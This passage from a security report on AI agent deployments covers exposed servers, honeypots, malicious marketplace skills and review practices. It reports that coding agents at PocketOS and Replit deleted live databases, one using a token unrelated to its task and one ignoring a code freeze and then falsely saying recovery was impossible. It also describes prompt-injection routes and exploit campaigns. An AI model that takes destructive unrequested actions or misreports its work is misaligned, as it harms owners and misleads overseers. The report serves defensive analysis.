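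Hosts that use prebuilt server images can keep installing an old version after a fix is released. If a host built its image before 29 January, new servers will have the flaw until the host replaces the image, and existing servers will have it until their owners update. A count of vulnerable versions therefore depends on how quickly hosts rebuild their images as well as how quickly owners update.

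Bitsight saw the number of installations under the name Moltbot keep rising after the project had become OpenClaw, though Cruz expected it to fall. Cruz didn't find the cause. Old images would explain the rise, but so would old tutorials and installation scripts.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on updates, although they studied Ollama. For each of five flaws, they identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again on the last day of the study. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had moved to a fixed version, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Depending on the flaw, another 882 to 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date, already running a version without the fix.

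The overall share of old versions could still drop quickly. For one flaw fixed in 2025, the share fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old installations disappeared and newer ones replaced them. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses rather than machines, so an owner who updated and received a new address would count as a disappearance. Even so, their results suggest that a falling share doesn't prove owners are patching.

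### Whether one-click images caused the exposure

Some commentators blame the exposure on products that speed up deployment. BestHub points to Chinese tutorials and one-click scripts that often leave out security settings. The main statistical evidence for this is that exposed installations cluster at a few cloud companies, several of which sell quick ways to start a server. Each company's share varies a lot from scan to scan.

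| Scan | Alibaba Cloud | DigitalOcean | Tencent Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Censys, 31 January | At least 30% | Not given | Not given |
| OpenClaw, Hunt.io, 3 February | 26.4% | 35.2% | 12.3% |
| OpenClaw, SecurityScorecard, 9 February | 45% | 24.5% | Not given |
| OpenClaw, CyberDesserts, 31 March | About 19% | Not given | About 22% |
| Ollama, Xu and colleagues, year to February | 9.75% | 2.46% | 4.66% |

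Concentration at cloud companies is partly inevitable because scans find machines with public addresses. Most rented cloud machines have one, while home routers hide most laptops. Hunt.io examined 2,500 of its addresses and found 98.6% on cloud or hosting networks, but this is weak evidence of where most people run OpenClaw. Censys warns that its Alibaba figure probably reflects "visibility bias", meaning the scan detects machines on some networks better than on others.

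The Ollama figures allow a rough check because Ollama scans are also biased toward public addresses. DigitalOcean's share of exposed OpenClaw installations was about 10 to 14 times its share of exposed Ollama servers, depending on the scan. The general visibility of clouds can't fully explain that difference, but the one-click image isn't necessarily the cause. Language models need powerful hardware, whereas an OpenClaw server that uses an outside model can run on a $5-a-month machine, and DigitalOcean is a popular source of cheap servers. DigitalOcean also offers a one-click Ollama image, as Xu and colleagues mention, yet it hosts only 2.46% of the exposed Ollama servers.

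The dates also weaken the case that one-click images caused the exposure. AWS launched its OpenClaw image on 4 March, so it did not contribute to the February totals. A DigitalOcean engineer described that company's version on 30 January, only four days before Hunt.io published its results. In those results, 68.9% of panels still had the name Clawdbot, which the project had dropped on 27 January. Unless DigitalOcean's image contained an outdated release, most of those panels probably came from manual installations.

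Cruz describes how such installations become public. The owner rents a server, often on an online influencer's advice, and sets the gateway to accept outside connections. OpenClaw then displays an error because the connection isn't encrypted, along with the name of the setting that gets around the problem. Some owners change that setting, while others put a proxy in front of the gateway. In both cases, the owner exposes the agent manually, without using a prebuilt server image.

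The claim also conflates having a reachable dashboard with having a poorly protected one. The DigitalOcean and AWS images publish the dashboard on purpose, so nearly every working copy should count as exposed, and in that sense the images do cause exposure. But their token and pairing may protect these copies better than the token "a" protects a manual installation, and a scan that counts only panels doesn't measure that difference.

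Hosting companies have the data to settle whether one-click images make OpenClaw servers more or less secure. For each month, a host could count the servers that customers started from its image and those on which they installed OpenClaw another way, then scan both groups for public panels, missing logins and old versions. If, for example, 5% of image installations and 20% of manual ones lacked a working login, the image would look like an improvement, even if it accounted for most of the public panels. Customers who choose images may differ from those who don't, so a better test would be to change one default in the image and compare servers started just before and just after the change. None of the scanning companies reports such a comparison.

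Xu and colleagues calculate that ten cloud and hosting companies account for 46.69% of their Ollama observations, so better defaults and customer warnings from those companies could reach nearly half of the observed cases.

### Intruder's scan of AI services

Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, looked beyond OpenClaw. In an article for The Hacker News, it described using certificate logs to list just over two million hosts with one million exposed services. Many of the AI programs it found had no login. Intruder read their source code and found that many projects leave the login off by default, and some put a new user straight into an account with full management rights.

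Intruder found more than 90 installations of agent-building tools, such as n8n and Flowise, open to anyone, in sectors including government and finance. A visitor could read and change an agent's instructions and workflows. One Flowise installation showed its list of credentials but hid their values. An attacker could still have used the tools connected to those credentials without seeing the values.

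Intruder also sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. The other 69% may also have been unprotected, since Ollama has no built-in login and a server might fail to answer because it was overloaded or had a broken model. Across all the servers, Intruder identified 518 models as well-known commercial ones, which the owner would normally pay for.

Intruder calls AI infrastructure the most exposed software it has ever investigated, but gives no rates for other software. It also doesn't state what share of the million services lacked a login, so the 90 open agent builders it found can't be turned into a percentage. A search based on certificate logs probably favors people who set up a domain name and encryption, and it would miss a server known only by its IP address.

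### How soon strangers find an exposed agent

Researchers measure attackers' interest with honeypots, decoy servers that imitate a real service and record every visit. Cruz quotes the operator of a honeypot on OpenClaw's port, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. More skilled visitors ignored the model and sent commands straight to the gateway, using command names from OpenClaw's code. BestHub describes an experiment in which an exposed installation was "probed and compromised within minutes". If this is the same honeypot, "compromised" is too strong, because the operator described only attempts.

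A larger study, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), imitated Ollama instead of an agent. It ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two at DigitalOcean and two on a university network. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, an average of about 870 per decoy per day, but one address sent up to 63,690 requests to a single decoy. About 79% of the requests only asked which models or version the server had, as a harmless research scanner would.

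A small part of the traffic was clearly hostile. Some visitors tried to make the server read files containing cloud credentials or login keys, and others sent code for mining cryptocurrency. One group tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for a Bitcoin donation. A few visitors offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to see whether they could use it as an agent. The decoys did not run a real model, so the study could not show whether any of these attempts would have worked.

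Elzer and colleagues also describe HIVE-AI, an earlier decoy project that imitated five AI services, including one called ClawBot. The project logged 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days.

Decoys that imitate OpenClaw's dashboard at ordinary web names have received much less traffic. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) lists 25 events from seven sources on 4 June, 24 of them generic probes, and six events on 15 June, all generic. Between 10 March and 13 April, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs research decoys, logged 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products. A panel at an obscure web name may therefore attract less attention than one left on the default port.

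On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing the default port, 18789, and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other software also uses that port, so not all of the probes were aimed at agents. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026), from the security company Flare, claims that exploitation began within 72 hours of OpenClaw's wide adoption. That interval starts when the software became popular, so it doesn't show how soon a new server is attacked.

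## Reported incidents

Incident reports describe actual losses, unlike honeypots, which record what attackers try on systems that hold nothing of real value. Some reports are much better confirmed than others.

Three cases involved real harm. Coding agents deleted live databases belonging to SaaStr in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026, without any attacker. In the third case, an attacker broke into more than 900 companies and stole their keys. The evidence on agent builders such as Flowise is less direct, because researchers saw most of the attacks on machines they had set up as targets. At Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers found an open database but reported no misuse by anyone else.

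### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on the cloud host Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of that database to 24 April 2026. That day, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes.

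Crane, the founder, described the incident on X soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud disk that holds a database. It searched for a Railway token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single deletion request. Railway's programming interface (API) didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

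PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the broadest level. But Abdelwahab concedes that the setup didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

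If that description is right, the tokens can be narrower than Crane says. But the levels Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not which actions it allows. PocketOS presumably needed to change domains on its live service, so a token limited to the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live database. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented this.

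The two accounts of the backups also differ, partly because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover anything. He reported that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted them too, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote after Railway had recovered the data. He says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, someone who appears to work for Railway wrote that the company is separating backups from volumes so that a deletion can't remove both, which supports Crane's account of where the backups were stored.

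If Railway recovered all the data, as Abdelwahab says, the lasting harm was disruption, which was still serious for a small company. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane discovered the deletion himself and contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. Railway confirmed the token, the request and the deletion, so the main facts don't depend on Crane's account alone. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane says more specifically that the agent's task was in staging and that the token gave it access outside that environment.

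Crane also published what he calls the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. He says these rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. This suggests that written rules didn't stop the deletion, but the confession is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked for its reasons writes an explanation after the event, which may be wrong.

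Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced the same delay for volumes deleted through the API. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and plans to make each token's access level clearer.

The delay would probably have spared the rental companies the disruption that Saturday. But it doesn't help an owner who notices after three days, and it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from copying data. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own tool server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a customer selects. An agent can still misuse any tool that changes or deletes something, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

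### Replit's shared database

On Replit, a customer describes an app, an agent writes it, and Replit hosts it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit to build an app for the community's members.

Replit gave the app one database for both testing and live data, so the agent had direct access to live records while it was still writing the software. SaaStr admits that its team never considered that testing and live data might share a database.

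According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, including eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr eventually got the data back. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

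The agent's false answer about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion. SaaStr says that the answer nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A customer without technical skills may have nobody but the agent to ask, particularly on a service that sells the agent as a substitute for a programmer.

Lemkin made the incident public, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that within days Replit was testing separate databases for development and production (the live version of an app).

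Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column. When the customer publishes a new version, Replit applies these changes to production, but it first flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. If a customer deletes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

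This protection covers the databases that Replit manages. An app can also use another company's database, with the login stored among the app's secrets. The agent can check those secrets, so it may be able to change live data in that database. Copied apps also remained a problem. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database login, so both apps used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

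Replit's fix is stronger than Railway's because Replit's agent can no longer delete live data, whereas Railway still carries out a deletion request but gives the owner time to reverse it. Replit's approach would be harder for Railway to implement because its customers' deployment scripts use the same API as agents, and Railway can't easily distinguish a script's request from an agent's if both use the same token.

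### A thief's collection of keys

In April 2026, an attacker left a server holding more than 13,000 files open to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes what investigators found there. The attacker had been breaking into websites through React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw affecting sites built with the Next.js framework. Automated software scanned millions of targets, broke in where it could, and searched for credentials. It mainly collected `.env` files, where developers often store keys as readable text.

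A file of "confirmed hits" indicates that the attacker broke into more than 900 companies. An online archive held over 30,000 distinct `.env` filenames from 10 to 21 April. It had more than 65,000 entries in total because the attacker uploaded many files repeatedly. Neither archive figure measures the number of working keys or the number of victims, since one company can have many such files.

Keys for AI services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were the largest category. The DFIR Report doesn't say whether any victim hosted an agent, and any website that uses a model to summarize text or answer questions also needs such a key. OpenClaw appears in the files as one of the attacker's tools, used alongside Claude Code to run and improve the scanner. The campaign is therefore good evidence that plaintext keys are dangerous, whether or not an agent uses them.

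The operator tested stolen credentials and then focused on companies in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The server held bank account data, tax records and social security numbers from one tax advisory firm. It also held business records from two other companies, but the investigators couldn't establish how the attacker had breached those companies.

Most of the evidence comes from the attacker's logs, which are more reliable than a boast on a criminal forum because the attacker apparently kept them for private use. The scanner may still have recorded some false successes. The DFIR Report says that its investigators contacted the major victims directly and involved law enforcement, but it doesn't say how many companies replaced their keys. It recommends, among other steps, moving keys out of `.env` files, limiting what each key permits, and sending outgoing traffic through a logging proxy.

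### Attacks on Flowise, n8n and Langflow

Much of the evidence about attacks on agent builders comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited flaws. It runs decoys called canaries, which VulnCheck (2025) describes as real vulnerable machines, not imitations like ordinary honeypots. An attack on a canary can succeed completely, and researchers can watch what the attacker does next. But no customer loses anything, so successful attacks on canaries don't count as breaches.

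Flowise lets users enter settings for connecting an agent to an MCP tool server. A flaw, CVE-2025-59528, made Flowise run those settings as code without checking them, so an attacker could take over the machine and read its files. The attacker needs an API token, according to Flowise's advisory, which SecurityWeek cites in *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*.

Flowise fixed CVE-2025-59528, a critical flaw that allows remote code execution, in September 2025. VulnCheck reported the first attempts to exploit it in April 2026. All the activity VulnCheck had seen came from one address on the Starlink satellite network, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. VulnCheck also found 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody knows how many still had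 the flaw. Neither article names a victim.

The seven months also don't reliably measure how much time owners had to update. VulnCheck sees only attacks that reach its own systems or that others report, so it could have missed an earlier attack on a real company.

n8n automates tasks across business applications, and people also use it to build agents. A flaw in it, CVE-2025-68613, lets a logged-in user run commands on the server. Akamai, which sells internet security services, saw a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) exploiting the flaw in January 2026, about a month after its disclosure. On 11 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws and set a deadline of 25 March for action, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*. CISA gave no details of the attacks, according to heise online's *n8n*.

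In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines argues that owners should not ignore an n8n flaw that requires a login, because a second flaw, CVE-2026-21858, lets a stranger bypass the login. A public demonstration combines the two and works on versions released between October 2024 and November 2025. In March, VulnCheck found more than 14,000 n8n servers still vulnerable to the first flaw. Baines also cites reports linking exploitation of that flaw to MuddyWater, a hacking group sponsored by Iran.

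Baines has direct evidence that attackers use the login bypass, since VulnCheck saw it on its canaries. He infers that they combine it with the first flaw, because attackers who scan for targets on a large scale are unlikely to have a valid login for each server. This is plausible, though some owners may have left logins open or easy to guess. Confirmed victims are harder to find. WASOC's *N8N Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, mentions CISA's listing but says WASOC had received no reports of exploitation.

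Attacks on Langflow, another visual builder, give the clearest view of what attackers do once they get in. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of them first reported as exploited in 2026. CISA had listed six of the twelve. One of those six, added on 4 August, is part of a chain that can take an attacker from network access to administrator control, according to the security company Field Effect. VulnCheck's canaries recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws, but a single attacker may account for many of those attempts.

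The researchers started one Langflow canary on 12 May 2026 with automatic login turned on. Eight days later, an attacker had command-line access to the machine. On 30 May, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server. The program took about 20 seconds, so an owner who noticed it would have had almost no time to stop it.

An attacker on a different canary wanted computing power. The attacker got in on 22 April, began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May, and turned off the machine's audit log on 10 June. Two weeks later the attacker was using the machine to scan for other targets. A customer whose server was compromised this way could see an unexplained rise in its workload but would have no audit records after 10 June.

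Both attackers stayed for weeks, but VulnCheck was deliberately watching them, so the timelines don't show how quickly an ordinary owner would respond. The attacks show that agent builders attract some attackers who want credentials and others who want any machine they can use.

The number of exposed installations can be much larger than the number of easy targets. VulnCheck (2026) counted about 33,000 Langflow installations on the public internet in June. Reiter and colleagues later reported only "hundreds" of vulnerable active hosts. The methods may differ, and some owners may have updated or shut down their servers between the two counts. Still, the difference is large enough that Flowise's 12,000 to 15,000 shouldn't be read as a count of vulnerable machines.

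### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. The agents run elsewhere, and each logs in with a Moltbook token. The founder said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The website Moltbook kept its data on Supabase, a hosted database service. A site that uses Supabase can safely include a public key in the code it sends to visitors' browsers, provided the owner has set up row-level security, the rules that determine which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave every visitor administrator access.

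*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found the key within minutes while browsing the site in January 2026. They requested a few agents' records from the database and received the agents' tokens with them. The database exposed 1.5 million tokens and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. About 17,000 people owned all the agents, an average of 88 each, so the exposure affected far fewer people than the number of tokens suggests. Wiz's headline figure of 35,000 exposed email addresses is hard to reconcile with the tables it describes, one with over 17,000 users and another with 29,631 additional addresses, which together come to more than 46,000.

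A stolen token would have let an attacker post as an agent, but not run commands on its owner's machine. The ability to edit posts was more dangerous. Anyone could change any post on the site, and Wiz changed one to prove it. An attacker could have added hidden instructions to popular posts, exposing every agent that read them to prompt injection.

Wiz doesn't report that anyone did this or stole any tokens, so Moltbook counts as an exposure, not a confirmed breach. The exposure is well supported because another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same problem independently, and Moltbook's team worked with Wiz to fix it.

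Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the tables with the tokens by 23:29, but strangers could still edit posts until 00:44 on 1 February. Wiz then found more open tables, and Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00. Three hours is fast, but the team needed four rounds of fixes because each one covered only part of the database. Wiz doesn't say whether Moltbook also replaced the tokens.

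Wiz traces the whole exposure to one Supabase setting and suggests that AI tools should turn on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database. With that default, the founder would have had to remove the protection on purpose.

### Common causes and unreported cases

The two deletions and the Moltbook exposure happened because a credential or an agent could do much more than its job required, apparently without the owner's knowledge. PocketOS had a domain token that could delete a database, SaaStr had a coding agent with access to live records, and Moltbook had a public key with administrator access. In the attacks on agent builders and the mass theft of keys, attackers got in through software flaws, which might have affected even owners who set permissions carefully. Permissions still affected what the attackers could do with the keys they found.

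None of these cases is a confirmed prompt injection attack. The deletions had no attacker, and the known break-ins exploited ordinary software flaws. So they don't show a real company losing data the way the bicycle shop did. This is only slightly reassuring, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction acts under its own valid login, and several hosting platforms keep too few records for an owner to tell this apart from normal work.

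The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Owners quickly notice a deleted database, but they can miss a theft because the original data stays in place and nothing stops working. Some of the companies in the thief's files may have learned of the theft only because the thief left a server open.

Publicity also affects which losses become known and perhaps which ones a host tries hardest to repair. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive in public, and a national business magazine covered Lemkin's loss within days (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help on the company's forum after a mistaken command erased live data (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*), and was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled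 backups. The post doesn't mention an agent, and the command erased data inside the database, whereas in PocketOS's case the volume was deleted. But an agent can run the same command, and Railway's new 48-hour delay applies to volumes.

Successful deployments rarely produce reports, so reported incidents don't show how often agents fail. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 customers had agents that could delete live data, two known deletions would be a rate of 0.02%. If owners publicized only one deletion in 50, the true number would be 100, or 1%. The number of such agents and the share of deletions that owners publicize are both unknown.

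Railway may now be able to measure part of this by counting how often customers undo API deletions, which they can do for 48 hours. It would still have trouble telling an agent's mistakes from a person's unless customers gave their agents separate tokens.

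## Security review before launch

A pre-launch review checks an agent's permissions, credentials and safeguards before the agent gets access to live systems. It could have caught some of the causes of the reported incidents. For example, a reviewer who listed the keys that PocketOS's coding agent could read might have found the token the agent later used to delete the database. Setting up an agent by hand takes long enough that a colleague may ask questions, but a one-click deployment takes minutes and usually has no step where anyone else looks at the setup.

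### Eight steps and what one click removes

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) includes nearly all the steps below in some form. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cybersecurity agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The table applies the steps to the bicycle shop's support agent.

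| Step | What a reviewer would do at the shop | What one click mainly removes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | List who can send the agent text and what they could gain | The occasion: the setup never raises the question |
| Permission check | Compare the agent's access with the task of answering customers | Information: on some platforms the setup software writes the role |
| Credential inventory | List every key, where it is and how to cancel it | Information: the owner enters keys at different points and keeps no list |
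| Source check of add-ons | Find out who wrote each add-on and read its instructions | The person: the customer assumes that the marketplace has checked |
| Adversarial test | Send hostile emails to a copy with invented customers | The occasion: the first copy is already the live one |
| Logging | Have the agent do something and look for the record | Information: the customer doesn't know what the default logs omit |
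| Named owner | Decide who receives alerts and may stop the agent | The person: anyone with an account can press the button |
| Rollback plan | Practice stopping the agent and restoring the database | The occasion: nothing prompts for a plan before the first failure |

A threat model describes the likely attackers, how they could reach a system and what they could do there. The shop's threat model would fit on half a page. Strangers can write to the mailbox, the agent reads what they write, and the agent can open the customer table. Anyone who wrote down those three facts would probably notice the danger. The engineer had to consider each of them when she built the connections, but the owner's setup required only a model key and a browser.

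Reviewers have to check the permissions of the role in the customer's own account. AWS says that the roles its toolkit creates should never be used in production, but a customer who hasn't read the role can't tell which permissions to narrow. Permissions can also become unsuitable after launch. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only on the day it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its decisions, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. Reviewers should therefore set a date for the next review.

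In an adversarial test, someone plays the attacker. The tester might send the support agent 20 emails with hidden instructions and find that it follows none of them. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about 17%, and a real attacker can send more emails and word them differently. The agencies warn that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and cover only some real conditions. A successful attack is more informative, because one is enough to show that the agent needs narrower access.

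Rollback usually means returning an agent to an earlier version, which doesn't undo what it has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes early. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. A useful rollback plan identifies irreversible actions in advance and requires the agent to get a person's approval before taking them.

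One-click deployment makes these steps easy to skip, but doesn't prevent them. The OpenClaw images from DigitalOcean and AWS start without access to the customer's mailbox or database, so the customer could do the whole review after starting the server and before connecting any real accounts.

### Surveys of approval

A widely repeated figure on approval comes from a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they use. According to Shadow AI Watch, the research firm Opinion Matters questioned 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom. Only about 14% reportedly had full security approval.

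It's unclear what the 14% measures. Shadow AI Watch describes it as the share of agents that went live with full approval from security and IT, while DIGIT appears to describe it as the share of development teams. The two shares could be very different, since one team may run a single agent and another may run 50. Shadow AI Watch also calls the survey of 750 executives "separate", so the approval figure may come from other respondents. The remaining 86% includes agents with partial approval, so it isn't the share of agents that nobody reviewed.

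Gravitee and DIGIT give contradictory accounts of another result. Gravitee says 47% of agents are neither actively monitored nor secured, but DIGIT says companies monitor or secure 47% and leave more than half without oversight. Gravitee applies its percentage to an estimated 3 million agents to claim that 1.5 million are at risk of "going rogue". That figure estimates how many agents lack supervision, not how many will misbehave.

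The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is better evidence because its question is public and its publisher doesn't sell agent security. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports a sample of 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector leaders from 92 countries. The Forum asked whether respondents' organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In 2026, 64% said yes (40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them once), up from 37% a year earlier.

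This question covers AI tools in general, so a company that checks chatbots before buying them could answer yes without having reviewed an agent. It also measures whether a company has a review process, not how many deployments go through it. A company could review software purchases thoroughly and still miss an agent that an employee starts from a web page. The Forum's 64% and Gravitee's 14% could therefore both be accurate.

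Even when someone approves an agent, that person may not work in security. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments. Security chiefs had that authority in only 15.8% of organisations. A technology chief can ask the security team for advice before signing, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the same executive is often responsible for getting the agent into service on time, which is a reason to approve it.

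Reviewers also need to know that an agent exists. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation. SecureWorld reports that abandoned trial projects leave working credentials behind. An inventory made at launch would help to find these credentials. Okta sells identity management, so it benefits from these worries, but it has less reason to exaggerate how unsure its own customers feel.

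A survey of incidents can show whether review helps only if it compares incidents among reviewed and unreviewed agents of similar kinds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which summarizes a survey commissioned by Zenity, reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Without a comparison between reviewed and unreviewed agents, the case for review rests mainly on the security tests and incidents, where anyone who looked could have seen the dangerous permissions.

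### What developers disclose about their own tests

A customer who has no time to test an agent might rely on tests by its developer. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence of such tests in 30 widely used agents. They recorded 45 facts about each agent as of 31 December 2025, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and letters to the developers. Eight of these facts concern safety, such as whether the agent runs in a sandbox and whether outsiders have tested it.

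The researchers found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 safety entries covering the 30 agents. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. The researchers could document outside testing for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

Business platforms, the category that includes agent builders such as Copilot Studio, disclosed the least.

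| Type of agent | Safety entries | No public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 96 | 42 (44%) |

Staufer and colleagues found that builder platforms generally offer safeguards as optional modules that customers set up themselves. Seven of the 13 business platforms described options for adding safeguards but no sandbox. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets companies assemble agents from templates, names the firm that ran a penetration test but publishes neither the method nor the results. Customers therefore can't tell whether the test covered prompt injection or what the testers were able to access.

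Missing information doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests. Companies may keep results private to avoid helping attackers, or share them with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test any agents themselves, so a well-documented agent could still be less secure than a poorly documented one.

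The Index's list of agents with open-source code doesn't include OpenClaw, which is a further gap for anyone deploying it. On a builder platform, even a full set of test results would cover only part of what goes live. Staufer and colleagues explain that the platform can't anticipate every use of a business customer's agent, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. A developer's test could show that an agent resists common attacks, but it couldn't detect that the bicycle shop's owner had connected the wrong database login.

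### ClawHub and the missing check on add-ons

OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills, add-ons that teach an agent to do a task such as summarizing videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Most come from ClawHub, a public marketplace that wasn't vetting their code in early 2026. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* describes ClawHub at the time as open and lightly moderated, and CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions* reports that worry about the lack of vetting led to an audit. A customer who can't judge a skill's code may assume that the marketplace has checked it, as phone users do with app stores.

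The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, according to The Hacker News (2026). The malicious skills posed as ordinary tools, and 335 of them included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers.

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of the malicious skills seem to have come from a single campaign. Without that campaign, the audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%. So the 12% shouldn't be read as the normal share of dishonest publishers. It does show how easily one determined group could publish malicious skills, apparently uploading most of them within a week. The number of malicious skills doesn't show how many people installed them.

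Atomic Stealer would not run on a typical rented server, which uses Linux, so customers of one-click images have some protection from it unless they follow the instructions on their own Mac. Using Linux would not protect them from a skill that attacks through the agent itself. Unit 42 later pointed out that OpenClaw doesn't isolate skills from the agent, so an installed skill can use the agent's files, shell and logged-in accounts without exploiting any software flaw.

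Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded within days by letting users report suspicious skills. This helps later users, but somebody has to install a skill or read it closely before reporting it. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) also describes a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. A scanner, whether VirusTotal's or OpenClaw's own, can recognize a known malicious file, but it may miss a plain sentence that tells the user to download something from another website.

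Skills can also be risky when their authors mean no harm. Digital Applied reports that the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 (7.1%) exposed keys, tokens or passwords in the text the model receives. An antivirus scan would not flag these mistakes, because the skills contain no malicious program, but a reviewer who read the instructions might notice them.

### Official guidance and restrictions

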